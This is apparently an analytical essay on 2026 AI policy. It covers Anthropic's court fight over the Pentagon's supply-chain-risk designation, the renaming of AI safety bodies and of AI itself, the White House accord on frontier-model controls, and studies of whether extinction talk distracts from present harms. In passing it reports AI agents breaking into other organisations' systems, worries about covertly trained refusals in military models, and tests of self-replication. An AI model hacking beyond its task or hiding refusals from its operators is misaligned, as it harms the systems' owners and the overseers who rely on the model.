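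The argument from democracy shows that Anthropic shouldn't command the army, but not that the company has to sell to it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), but accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a supplier that keeps the business and "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, since a company that sells a product only for some purposes is declining the rest of the business.

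How much power Anthropic's refusal gave it depends on whether the Pentagon could use another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many. If so, Anthropic was deciding only what it would take part in. If Claude was irreplaceable, the refusal was closer to a veto, and the Pentagon did give itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. But the Defense Production Act exists for products the country can't do without. It is unclear whether the government could have used the Act to remove a company's terms of use, but doing so would at least have been consistent with saying it needed Claude.

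Anthropic also had almost no way to enforce its limits. It can't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Scientific American asked whether the company could maintain its ethical limits inside classified networks. Lin's findings suggest that it could only if the Pentagon kept its word. This makes the accusation that Anthropic had a veto less convincing, but it also means the limits protected Americans less than they seemed to.

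### What other companies and their employees did

Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to provide models for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform, and Hegseth said the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI reached a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, reportedly without the limits Anthropic had wanted. The agreement was said to include a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to staff. He apologised after the message leaked. He had written it within hours of losing the government's business to a competitor, so it is weak evidence of what the safety layer does.

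If the Pentagon did want to profile Americans, it could probably use another company's model. Anthropic can avoid taking part in something it thinks is wrong, which matters morally, but one company's refusal can't protect the people under surveillance. Only a law that applied to every supplier, and to the Pentagon's own systems, could protect them.

Congress hadn't settled the matter. The law required Hegseth to notify several congressional committees of the designation. He sent the letters, but they didn't describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

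Some employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage "professional debate" about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the Washington case too, as did 149 former judges and a group of former heads of the military services, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Clearinghouse lists only one brief, Thayer's, in support of the Pentagon before the September ruling.

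### Was the designation a fitting answer?

A buyer can usually end a contract when a supplier refuses its terms. Lin (2026) made clear in a March order that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose other suppliers. Hegseth's measures went much further by barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

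The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, whose main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later stopped defending this claim, because Anthropic has no access to installed models and they don't change by themselves. It still worried that a company with strong moral objections might secretly train its next model to refuse certain military work, and that a refusal that first appeared in combat could get people killed. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and nobody can fully inspect the results of training. In 2025 Claude did refuse some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

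The worry is reasonable, because the Pentagon's tests of each new model could miss a hidden flaw. But it applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Michael had based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The evidence suggests that the measures were mainly a punishment. The government didn't behave as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with advanced cyber skills. The Pentagon might have considered Anthropic safe enough for cyber defence but not for combat, which could explain the talks about Mythos but not why contractors had to stop buying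 Claude for their civilian work. Even before the ultimatum, Scientific American reports, a senior official had told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand".

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and wrote that its stated reasons seemed "pretextual", as Breaking Defense (2026) reports. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

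The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

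| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| By doing what? | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotaging or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, it punished Anthropic for criticising it | No |
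| Result | The designation and the wider bans were illegal | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation, because it changes how the product works. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". They held that the law was about what the company does, not why it does it, so the security claim overrode the moral one.

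This reading is too broad. Practically every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all of them would count as manipulating their products. The law also sets other conditions, such as a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But if judges defer to the Pentagon on these too, it can exclude almost any AI company it likes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

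Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading better fits a law about hidden threats, because Anthropic put its limits in the contract instead of concealing them as a saboteur would. The word "manipulate" is still broad enough to support the majority.

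The two limits in dispute were contract terms, but the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude through training. That reasoning could also reduce safety, because it gives a developer that wants to avoid a designation a reason to train fewer safeguards into its models, including safeguards unrelated to this dispute.

### Several framings on each side

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and its supporters backed the request for very different reasons. Seventeen former national security officials argued that excluding Anthropic would weaken the United States against China and discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Catholic theologians argued that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic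 Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI against the company. If a company says its technology could threaten the world, the military has some reason to be wary of relying on it. But such warnings apply to all frontier models, including those that replace Claude at the Pentagon. The warnings are also a reason for more human control over weapons.

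Anthropic itself uses the national security framing. In the statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei said the company had stopped cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party and supported chip export controls "to ensure a democratic advantage". His proposals for pacing AI would also preserve the American lead. A company can consistently want democracies to be stronger than their rivals and refuse to help them spy on their own citizens, because freedom from such spying is one reason to prefer democracies. But a company that describes the contest with China as decisive will find it harder to justify withholding a useful tool from its own country's military.

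The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to do so. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't prevent the rest of the government from using them.

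## How governments renamed AI safety and AI itself

In 2025 the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes, and in 2026 the US government renamed AI itself. An official name is good evidence of how a government wants people to see an issue, but weaker evidence of what the government does, because a name is much easier to change than a policy.

### From safety to security

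Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models. The government said it would study risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility that humanity loses control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which it shares with the Home Office.

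The government had dropped bias from the institute's original range of risks but kept loss of control. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. In July it announced the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Kyle had said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and this was nearly true of the research that mattered to people worried about extinction. Loss of control is much easier to describe as a security problem than a biased hiring system is, and *Superintelligence Strategy* described it that way a month after the renaming.

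The American institute was part of NIST, the government's standards agency, and tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from the institute's outside partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

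Despite that complaint, the new remit was largely about national security. The center kept the voluntary testing, focused mainly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine rivals' models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Lutnick's announcement didn't mention loss of control, but the Action Plan, released seven weeks later, called for research on controlling AI systems.

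### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

Trump has objected to the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he launched the Action Plan and called AI "pure genius". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces what followed. Trump tried out "supreme intelligence" that December and polled his followers on several names in September 2026. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and a week later he signed an executive order.

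Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full order, which directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

The order's stated reason for replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" is that today's systems do more than imitate human intelligence, so the old name understates what they can do. The White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, gives the same reason. Hindustan Times suggests a more political reason, that Americans had turned against AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose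 a new data centre in their community.

The order doesn't mention China, an enemy or a danger, so it isn't securitization. It reads more like advertising. The talk of rivalry came from Trump's own remarks. Commenting on a new government website, for example, he said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins".

For now, "Super Intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing US law, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. This includes spam filters. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities the order praises. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) gives the deadline as 28 November.

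No proposal seems to have become public by early December. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be made public. Only Congress can change the definition, and a change could affect which products fall under existing AI laws. A definition that covers only the most capable systems would leave spam filters without an official name, because agencies may no longer call them AI, while one that still covers everything wouldn't reflect the capabilities that supposedly justified the new name.

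### How far agencies complied

Agencies generally moved quickly. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, used the new term at the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that a State Department cable in October extended it to emails, speeches and official titles. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* describes a directive that gave Navy commanders 30 days to check their websites and public releases. NIST and the National Science Foundation posted notices that they were updating their language, and the National Institutes of Health told readers they might see both terms for a while.

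The White House was slower to make the switch than some of its agencies. Three days after the order, its website still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities. The order set no deadline, so the delay did not violate it.

NASA's compliance took the most work. Space.com obtained an internal plan and describes it in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The plan's four phases run into December and include a technical update that NASA expects to disrupt existing software connections. Staff must write "generative SI" and may not explain that SI was "formerly known as AI", though they can still say "machine learning" and "chatbot". In a recorded meeting, one participant objected that super intelligence and artificial intelligence "are two separate things" and that the change would confuse the public.

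The order has no force outside the government, but some of Trump's allies in the industry adopted the term anyway. Elon Musk said he would rename his AI company from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term on an earnings call. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that on 28 November, annoyed with a Fox News presenter, he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. The commission regulates securities markets, so it might be able to influence what companies write in filings, but not what a presenter says on television.

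The table compares how much the work changed along with each name.

| Old name | New name | What changed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Less attention to bias, more to crime | Model testing and research on loss of control |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New work on rivals' models and against foreign rules | Voluntary testing for security risks |
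| Artificial intelligence, in federal use | Super Intelligence | Official wording | The legal definition and existing rules |
| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Super Intelligence Office | Logo, website and title | Existing programmes and partnerships |

The Pentagon renamed its office on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* quotes the department's assurance that its programmes would "continue uninterrupted under the new banner". Marine Corps guidance says the rules on security, privacy and responsible use don't change with the name. The 2025 renamings came with changes to the institutes' purposes, while the 2026 one has so far changed little except documents and software.

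### Confusion with the older meaning

The new name is almost identical to the older term "superintelligence", which means AI far more capable than the best humans. Walker found it unclear whether Trump meant to invoke this idea, and the White House didn't immediately answer when asked. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

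The overlap can also confuse non-specialists about policy proposals. The day after Trump's UN speech, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar and Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence. In the older sense of the word, they wanted to prohibit a kind of system that most experts think nobody has built, but a reader used to the government's vocabulary could think they wanted to prohibit all AI, including spam filters.

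The new name may also make the existential framing harder to take seriously. On the day of the order, Trump launched America.gov, a website that is supposed to handle passport renewals and that the White House describes as using super intelligence. People who know the term from a passport website might wonder why anyone thinks super intelligence could end the human race. An official who believes this can still explain it, but has to describe the feared system at length because the short term for it now means something else.

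### Rejecting control and opening talks

Trump gave much of his response to the calls for pacing in the same UN speech, ten days after Dario Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that it would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He compared warnings that AI would kill everyone to the "hoax" of climate change. He also said "we have to be careful", but did not say how.

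Three days later his government announced a dialogue on AI with China, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both followed Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the US called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November at the latest. It is unclear whether it took place or produced anything, so the dialogue's only known achievement is the agreement to talk. Still, an incident channel could be valuable, because a quick explanation might stop Beijing from mistaking a break-in by runaway American AI agents for sabotage. Officials can use such a channel even if they disagree about what to call the technology or whether it is a greater danger than the rival government.

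The talks fit Trump's speech better than they first appear to, because he objected to international control and the talks leave both governments free to do as they like. That freedom is also why they fall well short of the verifiable agreements Amodei wanted.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day he signed the order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names OpenAI's signatory as its president, Greg Brockman, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

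The one-page accord is voluntary. It asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to adopt four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
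4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord adds that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord's outside auditors resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, but it doesn't guarantee them the access that employees have. The meetings resemble the coordination he proposed, but they don't limit the speed of progress. None of the four layers would slow a company whose controls worked.

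The clause about hacking makes most sense as a response to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. It is a small case of translation, because it treats AI systems that act against their developers' wishes as a cybersecurity problem. Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, and a week later signed a document about the alignment of models and the "safety of their systems". Fifteen months earlier, his administration had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. The incidents probably did more to bring the word back than any change of framing.

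### Self-policing or coordination

Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", which is also what critics of the accord object to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that technology billionaires can't be trusted to police themselves, citing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

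The accord's details support the critics. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Auditors check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, not to the government or the public.

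Even this limited audit could catch some failures. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor who asked only whether OpenAI's monitoring was switched on would have found the problem.

Supporters see the accord mainly as a way for competitors to move together. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Zuckerberg, who called it significant that every major American laboratory had made the same commitments. A shared promise does make each company less afraid of falling behind, if it believes the others will keep the promise too, though Zuckerberg has an obvious interest in a mild agreement.

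The promise may also have some legal force. Arnold & Porter warns that if a signatory broke its word, regulators or private parties could sue it for deceptive practices, and a listed company could face action for misleading investors. Customers could write the same checks into their contracts. But someone would first have to discover the breach, and the accord gives outsiders no way to do that.

### The Super Intelligence Force

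On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its membership is better evidence of the government's framing than its name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* notes that Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence agencies a prominent role in AI policy. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), Trump tasked the Force with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high".

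The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with his announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a broad remit that includes cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. The Force's reported charter also raises the possibility of legally requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. This would go further than the accord, because the government would no longer depend on companies to report such incidents voluntarily.

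Democrats doubted that the Force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and can now propose their own rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support bills that would make a risk management framework compulsory for frontier developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 and 67, so a binding law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Supporters of such a law can point out to Trump that he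 has already signed a document saying it might make sense.

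## Experiments on whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Critics of the existential framing often say that it displaces the moral one. They argue that while people debate whether AI will kill everyone, nobody deals with what it already does to people's jobs, privacy and creative work. This distraction argument rests on a factual claim, part of which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

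### The distraction argument

The argument spread in 2023, the year of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the editorial complained that doomsday stories push countries into a race that benefits technology companies, and that they let a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation.

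The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called warnings about extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, argued that companies talk about extinction to look responsible, and that this reduces the pressure on them to deal with the harm they cause now.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. Talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. If it does these things, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. This puts several different claims together, and each needs its own evidence:

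- Members of the public who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Legislators spend their limited time on future dangers at the expense of present ones.
- Funders move research money from present harms to the prevention of extinction.
- Companies talk about extinction to avoid answering for harms they have already caused.

Some of these could be true and others false. Voters might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever, for example, while the committee that should deal with it spends all its hearings on superintelligence.

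### What Hoes and Gilardi did

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. No one took part in more than one experiment.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

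Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three scales: whether AI is capable of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

The extinction headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in June, it rose by 0.31 points, but this wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

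The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
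| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, although most are too small to distinguish from chance. If reading about extinction made people care less about bias or misinformation, most of the estimates should have been negative.

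People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd because a catastrophe for all of humanity would surely matter more than misinformation. This suggests that the impact ratings are a crude measure.

### How far the result reaches

Only one estimate fits the distraction argument, but it deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with a p-value below 0.005 before adjustment for multiple tests. That adjustment makes it harder to declare that an effect exists, which is a sensible precaution when researchers claim to have found one. Here the claim is that there is no effect, so the adjustment makes the conclusion easier to reach.

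The larger June experiment found no such fall. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the change of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Two differences between the experiments might matter. Half the May participants were British, and each person in May rated only one statement of each kind. Any effect on how seriously people take present harms is probably small.

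Hoes and Gilardi found their participants through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading about extinction for months, as many Americans did in 2026.

A more basic limitation is that participants can give everything a high rating. They can give both extinction and biased hiring a 9, but only one story can lead a newspaper's front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes. Ranking is a better test because one outcome can rise only if another falls, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

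A story about extinction often takes the place of another story, so the fairest experiment compares people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, rather than with people who read nothing. If stories about present harms raise concern about those harms, replacing them with stories about extinction leaves readers less concerned than they would have been, even if the extinction stories don't themselves lower concern.

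The experiments are good evidence against the claim about the public, at least in its simplest form, but they provide no evidence about legislators, funders or companies. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far when it cites the study to conclude that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true".

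### Legislators, research money and companies

The evidence about legislators is mostly a few examples. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that talk. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, though the examples are easy to check.

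When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the institute lost its work on bias but kept its work on loss of control, which makes this a better example for the critics. But the government's reason was security, so the national security framing probably did more than talk of extinction to displace the work on bias.

The House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from immediate issues. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the near-term risks it had in mind included cyberattacks, terrorist content, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation. If legislators stopped talking about extinction, they might well spend the time on problems like these rather than on those of authors or workers.

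The trade-off is easier to see with research money. If a foundation that spends $10 million a year on AI research moves $4 million of it from discrimination to loss of control, research on discrimination loses that $4 million. If warnings about extinction instead attract a new donor who would never have paid for work on discrimination, that work loses nothing. Swoboda and colleagues report that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, but this could be true in either case, since they might have received more without the warnings. Researchers would have to track individual donors' grants over time to settle the question.

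Swoboda and colleagues' reply about commercial investment is more convincing. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction.

Companies' motives are the hardest to test. Swoboda and colleagues think it would be risky for a company to frighten people deliberately, because a frightened public demands more regulation. They also note that Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, but this shows only that companies respond to harms that embarrass them. A better argument against the critics is that Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe didn't protect it in court. It gives more of these warnings than most of its competitors and still had to pay authors $1.5 billion.

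Executives can also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, while he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted many of the futuristic predictions. Companies have a reason to emphasize current problems if they want to avoid limits on their next model, or future risks if they face lawsuits over their last one, but these motives don't show which danger is greater.

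### Framing AI as a race with China

The national security framing could displace both of the others if fear of China made people less willing to regulate AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study by a research centre on AI governance, describes an early experiment on this kind of message. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some of them then read one of three short news articles:

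- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Agreement with the two policies was almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so participants didn't generally treat them as alternatives.

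The call to stay ahead of China may have had little effect because all participants, including the control group, had already read about an arms race. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of a further article, not how the idea of a race affects opinion. It also took place years before ChatGPT and included no questions about regulation or a pause.

Polls have asked about the trade-off more directly, though without testing different messages. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent of 2,000 Americans gave US leadership in AI the highest possible score for importance. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of respondents called it extremely or very important.

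Leading in AI is less popular when voters have to give up something else for it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. In a poll described by Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, protecting copyright was also more popular than leading China, but a coalition of artists' organisations had commissioned the poll.

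These results are compatible, since many people want the United States to lead and would still accept a slower pace for safety. A politician who quotes only the polls on US leadership therefore exaggerates public support for letting national security override other concerns.

### Attempts to reconcile the two

Price asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop all talk of extinction, but it doesn't help a funder who can pay for only one project.

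Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), recommend separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Resentment of the influence of executives who warn about extinction, for example, is no reason to think extinction less likely. They worry that if people focused on short-term risks and people focused on long-term risks can't discuss them properly, governments may fail to manage either kind.

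The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh looks for a connection between the risks themselves. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

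As a hypothetical example, AI-written falsehoods might make people distrust all news, while automation puts many of them out of work and cyberattacks repeatedly shut down hospitals. None of these would destroy a civilisation, but if a severe pandemic then arrived, the government might be unable to treat the sick or persuade anyone to follow its advice. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harm existing AI systems do to society can make other existential risks worse.

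If this is right, some work on misinformation and unemployment also reduces existential risk, and the two camps have less reason to compete. But it is uncertain how much the camps have in common, because societies often recover from severe shocks, and a permanent global collapse would take far more than the example describes.

The connection also has a drawback for the moral framing, because it treats present harms as important only as far as they contribute to a collapse. But Anthropic owed something to the writers whose books it pirated, even if paying them does nothing for the survival of civilisation. The paper on the UN's digital compact similarly criticises rich countries' existential framing for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

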